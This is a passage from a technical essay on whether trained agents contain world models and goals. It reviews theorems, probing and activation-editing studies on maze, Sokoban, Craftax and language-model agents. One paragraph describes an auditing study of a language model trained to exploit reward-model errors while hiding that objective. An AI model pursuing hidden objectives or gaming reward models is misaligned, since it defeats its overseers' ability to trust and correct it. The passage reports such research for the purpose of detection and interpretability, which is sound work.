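Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The theorem applies to any architecture, including a lookup table with a row for every combination of history and goal. If the table's answers were good enough, a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from them. The theorem therefore does not distinguish the structures that Garrabrant, Wentworth and Altair wanted to tell apart. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which excludes the environments Wentworth cared about.

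Richens and colleagues add that the activations of a capable network must encode the world model, because the policy is a function of those activations. But a probe might not find P in the activations at any one moment, because the recovery procedure compares the agent's responses to many goals. For the goal with r = 3, the network only has to determine that "more than 3" is the better choice, which it can do without representing 0.7.

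The model that the procedure recovers is also a model of the real environment, which may differ from the agent's beliefs about it. To recover those beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent has a world model and acts fairly consistently with it, so this argument doesn't show that such a model exists.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. The extension makes it easier to see how modest the conclusion is. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so after its first action an optimal agent could wander at random until it had made all its attempts. It has to understand only the arithmetic that determines which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the agent could even achieve such a goal without knowing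 it, and that penalising slow success might make the theorem false.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses internal structure more directly by asking what an agent's memory must distinguish. The proofs use bets about future observations and apply to agents that see only part of the environment, act partly at random and do well only on average.

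Suppose the maze agent has to bet on whether it would find cheese by going left, and the true chance is 80%. If it makes the wrong bet 10% of the time, it wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time instead of the best possible 80%, a relative shortfall of 7.5%. An observer who knew the shortfall could calculate how often the agent bet wrongly. An agent with a very small average shortfall must therefore nearly always make the right bet, except where the outcome is close to a coin flip.

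Suppose a light at the entrance shows which side the cheese is probably on, and the agent later reaches a junction that looks the same whichever light it saw. The chance of cheese on the left is 80% after a green light and 20% after a red one. An agent whose memory is the same after either light has to bet the same way in both cases. If the two lights are equally common, it wins only half its bets, which is 37.5% below the best possible rate of 80%. Any agent that does better than half must have a memory that differs depending on which light it saw.

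This conclusion is about the agent's internal state, so it is stronger than the claim that an observer could describe the agent as remembering. But Nayebi defines memory abstractly, as whatever function of the past determines the agent's choices. A controller can therefore meet the requirement either by storing its raw readings or by keeping an estimate.

Nayebi also derives a result called "informational modularity" for tests that fall into separate blocks. One block might contain bets about the cheese and another bets about whether a door is locked. If the agent's average shortfall approaches zero, its memory must preserve the distinctions that matter in every block, but the memory need not have a module for each block. The table shows two memories that preserve the same facts, one using two units and the other a single unit with four possible values.

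| Cheese | Door | Two units | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Open | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right | Open | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Right | Locked | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Left | Locked | 0, 1 | 3 |

In the two-unit memory, the first unit stores the position of the cheese and the second stores whether the door is locked. The single unit stores both. A linear probe could still read the door's state from it, since values above 1.5 mean the door is locked. But cheese on the left corresponds to 0 and 3, so no single threshold separates left from right, and a linear probe for the cheese would fail.

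Nayebi also proves that two highly competent agents must have matching memories if each memory encodes exactly the distinctions that the tests require. The memories match up to an invertible recoding, meaning that a one-to-one rule converts each into the other, as with the two memories in the table. The similarity transformations that mixed position and velocity in the boat's controller are examples of such recodings, but the theorem also allows nonlinear ones. It therefore doesn't guarantee that both memories store a fact in the same units, or even in forms that the same kind of probe can read.

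The agent's memory only has to hold the distinctions that the tests require. An agent should make the same bet whether the chance of cheese on the left is 60% or 90%, so it can bet perfectly without distinguishing between these chances. Nayebi shows that a researcher can recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with known odds. For example, an agent would show that it distinguished 90% from 60% if it preferred the bet to a lottery with a 70% chance of winning in the first case but preferred the lottery in the second. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

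### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Their theorem assumes far less about competence than Richens and colleagues or Nayebi do, but it gives the observer a larger role.

The observer chooses a good set, which contains the situations the agent is supposed to maintain. The agent is a good regulator if some starting conditions keep it and its environment in the good set forever. The observer then chooses a regulating set, a collection of combined agent and environment states that lies within the good set and that the system never leaves. The observer interprets an agent in a given internal state as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the regulating set.

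A thermostat with one bit of memory shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the temperature reaches 23°C and on when it falls to 19°C. Once this cycle is under way, the temperature is between 19°C and 22°C whenever the heater is on and between 20°C and 23°C whenever it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs.

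The thermostat's beliefs also update correctly. If it believes that the temperature is between 19 and 22 and heats the room for one step, it should next expect between 20 and 23. If the sensor does not report 23, only 20, 21 and 22 remain. The heater stays on, and all three values fall within the range that goes with "on". The thermostat's belief is slightly less precise than the evidence allows, which Virgo and colleagues permit because an agent may forget information it doesn't need.

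The theorem proves that every good regulator in its deterministic setting can be interpreted as having a goal and beliefs. But the observer chooses both the good set and the regulating set. Someone who cared only about keeping the room below 30°C could attribute a different goal and vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat. The theorem therefore can't determine which goal the thermostat has, or whether it has one at all.

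The attributed model can also be trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open is a good regulator with only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. The interpretation captures something useful about a detective who eliminates suspects, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues expect many systems of interest to lie between these extremes. Nayebi's bets can separate some of these cases, since a device with one internal state could not distinguish a green light from a red one.

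### Where the goal comes from

The recovery theorems concern knowledge of the environment and take the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their own procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that recovering both the goal and the world model from behaviour requires further assumptions, as the boat's two goals illustrated.

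In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent receives each goal as an instruction. The network has to respond to the instruction, but it could combine the goal with information about the environment in its first layer and never represent the goal separately after that. The boat controller receives no instruction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies agents with a single fixed reward. An environment with n states and m actions allows mⁿ policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Before seeing the policy, an observer regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Each policy is then optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because relabelling the actions turns one policy into another. Learning which policy is optimal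 therefore gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy for one reward contains about 46 bits of information. Such an environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals very little about most of them. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent represents this information.

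The argument for a separate world model is stronger when the agent learns its task late. In the repaired theorem from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and then receives further data that can determine which "game" it has to play. It must play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible. If the games are varied enough, the summary has to contain the full probability distribution of the system's state given the first data, and nothing else. The regulator stores the summary before it learns which game it will play, so the summary can't depend on the game.

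For example, suppose one set of readings shows that a boat's distance x from the wreck is exactly 2 units, while another set leaves 1 and 3 equally likely. If the agent only has to choose a displacement u that minimises the average of 4(x + u)² + u², the best choice is −1.6 in both cases, so its summary of the readings can be the same. If it might instead have to name the boat's exact position, it needs to remember which set it received. A varied set of possible tasks therefore forces the agent to keep information that any one task would let it discard.

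The theorem constrains internal structure, but the constraint depends on the requirement to store as little as possible and on the order in which information arrives. The summary can take any form from which the distribution is recoverable. Once the task is known, the regulator can combine task and summary in any way that gives the best action.

Even the case for a full world model is weaker when the task is fixed in advance. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that an agent can maximise expected utility by modelling how its choices affect utility, without modelling the rest of the environment. An example is the one-unit network that controlled the oscillator optimally without estimating the oscillator's second variable.

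## Testing whether an internal variable works as a goal

Researchers can infer little about a particular network's internal design from theorems about capable agents. To support a functional claim, they need evidence that some variable inside the network represents a goal and that the network uses it as one. They can try to decode the variable from the activations. They can also change either the goal or the world while keeping the other the same, and check whether behaviour adjusts immediately. Finally, they can edit the variable and observe what the agent does.

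### Decoding beyond the input

Successfully decoding a variable from a network's activations is limited evidence that the variable works as a goal, because an agent usually receives the relevant facts as input. If the whole maze is visible, for example, the picture shows where the cheese is and determines the shortest route. The activations of a network without memory depend only on its input, so they can't contain more information than the input does. A powerful enough probe could find the route from the raw picture alone. A probe can show that the network has made a variable easier to read, but only if the researcher trains the same kind of probe on the raw input and compares the results.

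Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in an 8 × 8 grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to look ahead. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer has 32 activations for every square, arranged in the same layout as the board. The agent's designers gave it no explicit world model.

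For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These facts concern the agent's future, so they don't appear on the current board. A linear probe given only the 32 activations for a square predicted them far better than one given only the square's raw contents. Adding the surrounding squares barely improved the probe on activations but improved the probe on raw contents much more. The network had therefore already collected information at each square about what the agent would do there.

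The raw-input probe was at a disadvantage because the contents of one square reveal little about a route across the board. The result still shows that the network computes something about its own future moves. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved over these rounds, as one would expect if the agent was still working out its route.

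The evidence from language models is less clear. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B text mazes in which each square was a single symbol, with A for the agent and G for the goal. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to narrow corridors. At each step the model wrote out some reasoning and then chose a move. The researchers trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt and from the end of the reasoning.

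One probe predicted the contents of a square from the model's activations and the square's coordinates. Using activations from before the reasoning, a small nonlinear network classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best accuracy was 75.7%, in mazes 11 squares wide, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred. The nonlinear probe rarely missed the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Even in the largest mazes, its top prediction for the position of the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true position. Other probes estimated the distance to the goal or predicted the model's next ten moves.

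| What the probe had to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | 3.2 steps off on average | 2.7 steps off on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

The probe read longer plans more accurately before the reasoning than after it, though it got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from a broad picture of the maze towards the choice of the next move. A simpler explanation for the improvement on the next move is that the model has usually chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, so the probe only has to read that choice.

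Arghal and colleagues compared their move probes with random guessing, which gets one move right 25% of the time and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. They did not report results for a probe given only the maze. Such a probe could beat 25% just by learning that the model tends to move towards the G. As a partial check, they varied the size of the probe, reasoning that larger probes should do better if the probe was solving the mazes itself. The largest probe did not consistently do better, but it was trained on only 3,000 runs, which may have been too few for a probe of that size.

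They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the true maze were right in the decoded one. The model may have been pursuing the goal sensibly on a faulty map, but a wrong move will sometimes be right on a faulty map by chance, since in open space two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal in the decoded mazes and about 87% in the true ones, so the decoded maps predicted its behaviour no better than the true ones.

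### Changing the goal and keeping the world

Psychologists who study perception often compare human performance with Bayesian decision theory. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes the theory using three functions. The prior gives the probability of each state of the world before the observer looks, the likelihood gives the probability of each sensory signal in each state, and the gain function gives the reward for each action in each state. An ideal observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain. The prior and the likelihood are information about the world, while the gain function represents the goal.

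People often perform close to the ideal set by Bayesian decision theory. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that this is only weak evidence that they carry out the Bayesian calculation. It describes a process that combines visual cues almost as well but works very differently. A lookup table could also do well. Suppose a person practises with two priors and two kinds of sensory signal. They could learn a good response to each of the four combinations by trial and error, without separately representing a prior, a likelihood or a gain function.

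Maloney and Mamassian therefore proposed a stricter test, which they called Bayesian transfer. An observer who stores the parts separately can learn a prior in one task and use it immediately in another with a new gain function or kind of signal. A lookup table has no entry for the new combination, so an observer who relies on one has to learn it from feedback.

People have passed this test in simple tasks. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment in which Hudson, Maloney and Landy trained people to touch a target after a prescribed time, so that the participants could learn how variable their timing was. The experimenters then introduced new rewards: touching the target in one time window earned five points, and touching it in another lost 15. People's arrival times were close to the best possible and showed no obvious trend over the session. A simulated learner that adjusted its timing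 after each penalty or miss reached similar averages, but its successive arrival times were correlated in a way that people's were not.

Balci, Freestone and Gallistel ran a version with mice that changed the environment but kept the goal fixed. Food arrived at one feeder after three seconds or at another after six, and the mouse had to decide when to give up on the first. As the experimenters varied the proportion of three-second deliveries, the mice switched feeders at nearly the best times, again with no discernible improvement over the trials.

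Harder tasks give less tidy results. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020) asked 26 people to find a hidden octopus on a screen, using eight dots that showed roughly where it was. Octopuses of two colours hid around different places, and one colour was more predictable. For that colour, an ideal observer who averaged the dots would give the average a weight of 0.47 when the dots were moderately scattered and 0.18 when they were widely scattered, with the remaining weight on the usual hiding place.

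People practised for 900 trials before any widely scattered dots appeared. When these dots appeared, people did not give them significantly less weight than the moderately scattered ones. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told people that one colour was more predictable. This time people gave the widely scattered dots less weight, though still much more than the ideal. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) also report in *Are we really Bayesian?* that people transfer such knowledge suboptimally.

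Failing the test is harder to interpret than passing it, because a person could store the parts separately and still combine them badly. In Kiryakova and colleagues' third experiment, people saw every level of scatter from the start, so they had nothing to transfer, but their weights were still far from ideal.

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a network that takes instructions. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes with keys and doors, the instruction to reach the G stayed the same while the maze changed. GPT-OSS-20B adjusted at once to a locked door, but it sometimes fetched the key when there was no door to open. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress this association. If so, part of its behaviour resembled a habit, like that of a rat that runs to where the water used to be.

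An example from Abel and Ho suggests a harder test, in which the experimenter combines two familiar goals. A rat knows how to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, and also how to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. It now has to collect all three. If the rat combined the goals first and then planned a route, it would get them all, but if it blended its two old routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

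A network that passes such tests can combine a new goal with old information about the world, but the tests don't show which internal variable carries the goal. They can't be used on the boat controller because it receives no instruction.

### Where the target is and what makes it the target

A network can represent the cheese's location whether it seeks the cheese, avoids it or ignores it, so decoding that location with a probe is not enough to show that the network has a goal. To support that claim, a researcher needs to find a variable that makes the cheese the target.

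Suppose an agent in a maze fetches either cheese or water, as instructed, and has now been told to fetch the cheese. Four easily confused variables respond differently to changes in the task.

| Change | Position of the cheese | Item to fetch | Square to head for | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves | Changes | Same | Changes | May change |
| The instruction changes to water | Same | Changes | Changes | May change |
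| The walls move | Same | Same | Same | May change |

Only the item to fetch is a goal separate from the map. The square to head for already combines the goal with information about the world, much as the boat's recurrent weight combines the effects of the cost and the noise. An agent could carry out either instruction perfectly while storing the square and discarding the instruction. A researcher who found the stored square would know what the agent was steering towards, but would not have found a separate goal.

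An agent that only ever fetches cheese could store the cheese's position and have fixed weights that always steer it there. None of its activations would then represent the goal of getting cheese separately from the cheese's location.

In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, G always marked the goal, so their probes for the goal square can't distinguish a record of where the G is from a record of where the model is heading. A simple test would be to keep the maze the same but instruct the model to reach the K instead. A probe trained to find the G should still find it if the activations record the contents of the maze, but should point to the K if they record the destination.

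The same confusion can arise with more abstract goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an objective that it would not reveal. They first taught it about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Three teams of researchers who did not know the objective uncovered it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into simpler features that people can often interpret.

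A feature that responds to text about reward models' errors could represent knowledge of the objective without helping the model pursue it. A model that had gone through only the first stage of training would probably have such a feature too, since it would also know about the errors. Researchers who study reward models also know about these errors but don't write their answers to exploit them.

The model's behaviour gives better evidence of pursuit. Marks and colleagues found that the model also exploited errors that the second stage of training had never rewarded. It had combined what it knew about those errors with a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly. A table of rewarded tricks would not produce this transfer. To find out what a particular feature contributes, a researcher could suppress it. If the model stopped exploiting the errors but could still describe them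 accurately, the feature would be part of the pursuit. If the model could no longer describe them either, suppressing the feature might only have removed knowledge that the pursuit relied on.

### Editing the variable

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to find and edit a goal inside a trained network. Other researchers had trained the network to steer an agent to cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese within a 5 × 5 block at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

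Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divided, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The choice therefore depended partly on the maze's layout, and the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby.

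The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and picked out 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Paths to two different squares often begin with the same move, so the channels could matter a great deal even though 40% is well below 100%. The 11% figure suggests that the channels also carry information besides the position of the cheese.

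When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to the chosen square. This measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking its location.

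Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but their evidence also fits the view that the channels only record where the cheese is. The agent sometimes ignored the edited square, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, so a high activation marks a square without guaranteeing that the agent will go there. In another experiment, they measured how the activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved as if it could not see it. Hiding the cheese in this way changes the agent's information about where the cheese is, but doesn't necessarily change what the agent would do with cheese it could see.

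Bush and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on their Sokoban agent. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The probes had learned a direction in the activations for each possible answer. To discourage the short route, the researchers added the direction for "never" to the activations for its squares, and they also added the direction for the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made similar edits with random directions of about the same size.

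| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked fairly often, perhaps because anything that puts the agent off the short route leaves only the long one. Their success rates varied widely from one set of random directions to another. The contrast with edits that used the probes' directions is clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked. Bush and colleagues show examples in which, after an edit with the probes' directions, the probes detected a new plan that continued along the long route, although the researchers had marked only its beginning.

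This is strong evidence for a functional claim about plans, that the network carries information about its future route and uses it to choose moves. It doesn't show that some variable carries the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets, because the edits changed the route but not that goal, and an edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle.

Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching on GPT-OSS-20B, using pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose the pairs so that no move was best in both mazes, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they copied the activations for the maze text or those at the points before and after reasoning where the probes had worked. Copying every layer at once changed the move when they copied the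 activations for the maze text or those just before the answer. The move stayed the same, as it should have, in 144 control cases.

The successful edits show less than they seem to, because neither isolates a variable. Copying every layer for the maze text is much like giving the model the other maze, since the model can get information about the maze only through those activations. Copying every layer just before the answer replaces the activations the model uses to produce it. The failed edits are more informative, because they show that a probe can read the goal's position from activations that do not control the move by themselves. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the relevant information is spread over many layers.

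The researchers did not edit the plans their probes had decoded, so it remains unknown whether the model uses those plans. They also moved the goal square without changing which symbol was the goal, so even a successful edit to a single layer would have shown only that the model used information about the target's location.

### Whether intervention assumes what it tests

Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to prove that an agent has a world model. In these experiments, a researcher edits what appears to be the agent's representation of the world and checks that the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent acts competently under such changes, which it can do only if it already has a causal world model, so the argument risks being circular. They also point out that when researchers train a probe on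 labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both together.

One reply is that these experiments can fail. Bush and colleagues measured how often the agent responded sensibly to their edits and compared this with the effect of random edits. Arghal and colleagues' edits to single layers failed every time. Intervention also helps with the worry about probes. If adding a probe's learned direction to the activations changes the agent's behaviour, the network itself must be sensitive to that direction. Richens and colleagues grant that probing may succeed where their own method fails, for example with an agent that knows its environment but plans badly.

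The objection has more force against the interpretation of a successful edit. In the three-weight boat network, suppose a researcher adds 1 to the activation whenever the output weight reads it and leaves everything else alone. The action is then

u = −2(ξ + 1)

Without noise, the boat comes to rest only when ξ = −1. The unit's equation, dξ/dt = −3ξ + y, then requires a sensor reading of −3, so the boat stops three units from the wreck. A controller with its target at −3 would behave exactly the same way, and so would one that still had the wreck as its target but treated its sensor as reading three units too low. The intervention shows that the activation affects steering, but it can't show whether the researcher has changed a goal or a belief. A researcher who concludes that the goal changed is assuming that the belief stayed the same.

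A more complex agent, such as a language model, can answer questions as well as choose moves, so the researcher can check whether an edit also affects its answers. Suppose an edit makes the model walk to the wrong square. If the edit changed its belief about the maze, the model should also name the wrong square when asked where the G is. If the edit changed its destination, the model should still answer correctly. This test assumes that the model's answers and moves use the same information about the maze.

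A researcher can also combine intervention with transfer by editing the network and then changing the environment. If the edit has given the agent a new destination, the agent should take another route when the direct corridor is closed. If the edit has only produced a particular sequence of moves, the agent should run into the new wall. Mini and colleagues' edits led the agent along different paths in different mazes, which counts against a fixed sequence of moves. But none of those mazes required the agent to avoid or ignore cheese on instruction, so the experiments could not separate the cheese's position from whatever made the agent approach the cheese.

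## Testing whether particular weights or activations hold the goal

A functional claim about a goal can be true even if nobody knows where in the network the goal is. To make a mechanistic claim, researchers have to identify the parts, such as forty units or a few thousand weights, and explain how those parts steer the agent. They also need evidence that the parts do this particular job and keep doing it when the situation changes.

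Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a mechanistic explanation should be falsifiable and should run step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the values it predicts at each layer also match the network's activations there. Even this stricter standard can't settle which goal the boat controller has, because the strong-goal and weak-goal accounts both predict the unit's activation correctly.

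Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three criteria from Harding for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and a researcher must be able to make the network misrepresent it by copying in activations from another input. These criteria suit an instruction to fetch cheese or water, which varies from one run to the next, but not a goal that never varies, because no activation can correlate with a constant. To find such a goal, researchers have to look at the weights or compare networks with different goals.

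### Removing and transplanting parts

A necessity test removes part of the network and checks whether the behaviour stops. A sufficiency test supplies the part, for example by copying it into another network, and checks whether the behaviour appears. A specificity test checks whether the part affects only that behaviour. Redundancy and distributed coding can make the results of all three tests misleading.

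Suppose the boat network has two identical units, each with an output weight of −1, instead of one unit with an output weight of −2. The boat moves exactly as before. If a researcher deletes one unit, the boat still returns to the wreck, but more slowly. Without noise, its distance from the wreck eventually shrinks like e⁻⁰·³⁸ᵗ instead of e⁻ᵗ. A researcher who deleted each unit separately and checked only whether the boat came back would conclude each time that the deleted unit was unnecessary, even though deleting both would leave the boat adrift.

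Distributed coding complicates sufficiency tests. Raising the weight on position in the boat's cost function from 4 to 9 changes the network's best recurrent and output weights. The table shows the average cost under the new goal when we copy the new values into the original network.

| Weights copied | Recurrent | Input | Output | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 1 | −2 | 12.25 |
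| Output only | −3 | 1 | −3 | 12.50 |
| Recurrent only | −4 | 1 | −2 | 13.13 |
| Both | −4 | 1 | −3 | 12.00 |

Copying either weight alone makes the network worse at the new goal than it was before, because the right recurrent weight depends on how strongly the engine will respond. A researcher who tested one weight at a time would conclude that neither held the new goal, even though copying both makes the network optimal for it.

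A part can also be necessary without being specific. Setting the input weight to zero stops the boat from returning, but only because it cuts the controller off from its sensor. Distributed coding makes specific parts hard to find, since a weight that depends on both the goal and the sensor noise will affect both steering and estimation. Redundancy can make a part look more specific than it is. Suppose a maze agent uses one record of its instruction both to choose moves and to answer questions, and has a spare record for answering. Deleting the first record stops the agent from following the instruction but leaves its answers intact, so the record appears to have been used only for choosing moves.

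*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such tests. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive.

### Finding a part and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the place where a language model stores a fact is the best place to change it. Earlier researchers had located facts by causal tracing. They corrupted a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where the answer returned. The results pointed to weights in the middle layers, and researchers used them to justify editing those weights.

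Hase and colleagues found that they could change a stored fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing indicated. Tracing did not help identify the best layer to edit when they wanted to replace a fact with a new one. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, success was related to the tracing results, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

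Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier work misjudged what the middle layers do because it never set out the steps by which the model produces its answer. Later work, such as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), took up the reverse question. The boat network also gives a reason for caution about using edits to locate a goal. To pursue the new goal, the network needs a recurrent weight of −4 and input and output weights whose product is −3. A researcher can get that product by changing the output weight to −3, or by leaving it at −2 and raising the input weight to 1.5. Both edits produce the same behaviour, but if a successful edit showed where the goal was, the first would locate it in the output weight and the second in the input weight.

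### Transplanting goals in Craftax

Thomas Bush, who led the Sokoban study, looked for goals in the activations and weights of a single agent. *Searching for Goals*, his account of the work, describes it as a small version of John Wentworth's proposal to find an advanced agent's search process and point it at a different goal.

The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, in which it earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements that require it to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. Bush chose the game because many of its tasks have prerequisites. For example, a pickaxe requires a crafting table, and the table requires wood. An agent that could plan over long periods would benefit from setting itself such intermediate goals. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that receives a record of its recent observations. Bush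 trained it for a billion steps.

Bush first trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. What the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next step obvious. Bush also tried to steer the agent using the directions the probes had learned, but this did not make it pursue other goals.

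He took these results as evidence that the agent doesn't represent explicit goals in its activations. They are evidence against the four candidates he tested, at least in a linear form, but weaker evidence against goals in general, because a probe can't improve much on the raw observation when the observation already gives most of the answer.

Bush then turned to the weights.

1. He trained the agent for a further 50 million steps with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows. A heavy penalty discouraged changes to the weights.
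2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed and copied only the most-changed ones into the original agent.
3. He measured how much of the new reward this agent collected over 1,000 episodes.

He did this for 12 rewards: hunting cows, snails, zombies or skeletons; making torches or arrows; gathering coal, iron, stone or wood; and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough to make the original agent perform as well on the new reward as the retrained one.

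Bush also repeated the training for one reward in five separate runs and found that the 25,000 most-changed weights overlapped substantially across all five. Five random sets of that size would almost certainly have no weight in common. Sets for different rewards overlapped too, especially when the tasks required similar skills, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When he copied in the sets for two rewards at once, averaging any weights they shared, the agent mostly pursued both.

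The transplanted weights clearly pass this sufficiency test, but this doesn't show that they held a goal before the extra training. All the runs started from the same agent, so the overlap may show where that agent is easiest to change. The penalty probably also helped concentrate the changes in a few weights.

Bush considers two explanations. The weights might evaluate actions with respect to a goal, in which case the transplant makes one goal count for more. Alternatively, they might hold reflexes, immediate associations between a situation and a response. Training the agent to gather coal would then strengthen whatever habits help it do so. He calls the results inconclusive but leans towards reflexes. He found no sign of long-range planning that could be redirected.

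The pattern of overlap fits this reading. If the agent had a reusable goal store, changing its target from zombies to torches would mean storing a different value in the same place. Bush instead found sets of weights tied to particular goals, and they overlapped most where the tasks required the same skills. He saw no way to use them to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. The boat's two transplanted weights also transfer a goal from one network to another, though neither weight stores the goal separately from information about the world.

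### Which part of the Sokoban network is the goal?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the Sokoban agent plans. The researchers studied a network of the same design as the one Bush and colleagues probed. It has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that corresponds to the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found 59 "path channels" that hold planned movements. For example, a high activation at one square of a "box right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square at different times.

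To test whether the network needs these channels, they erased what each one had stored from the previous step but let it respond to the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, cut it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent's own movement channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for edits based on probes. The success rate is lower for the movement channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

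The weights show how the network builds a plan:

- One set of weights responds to the picture of the board and starts short stretches of path next to boxes and targets.
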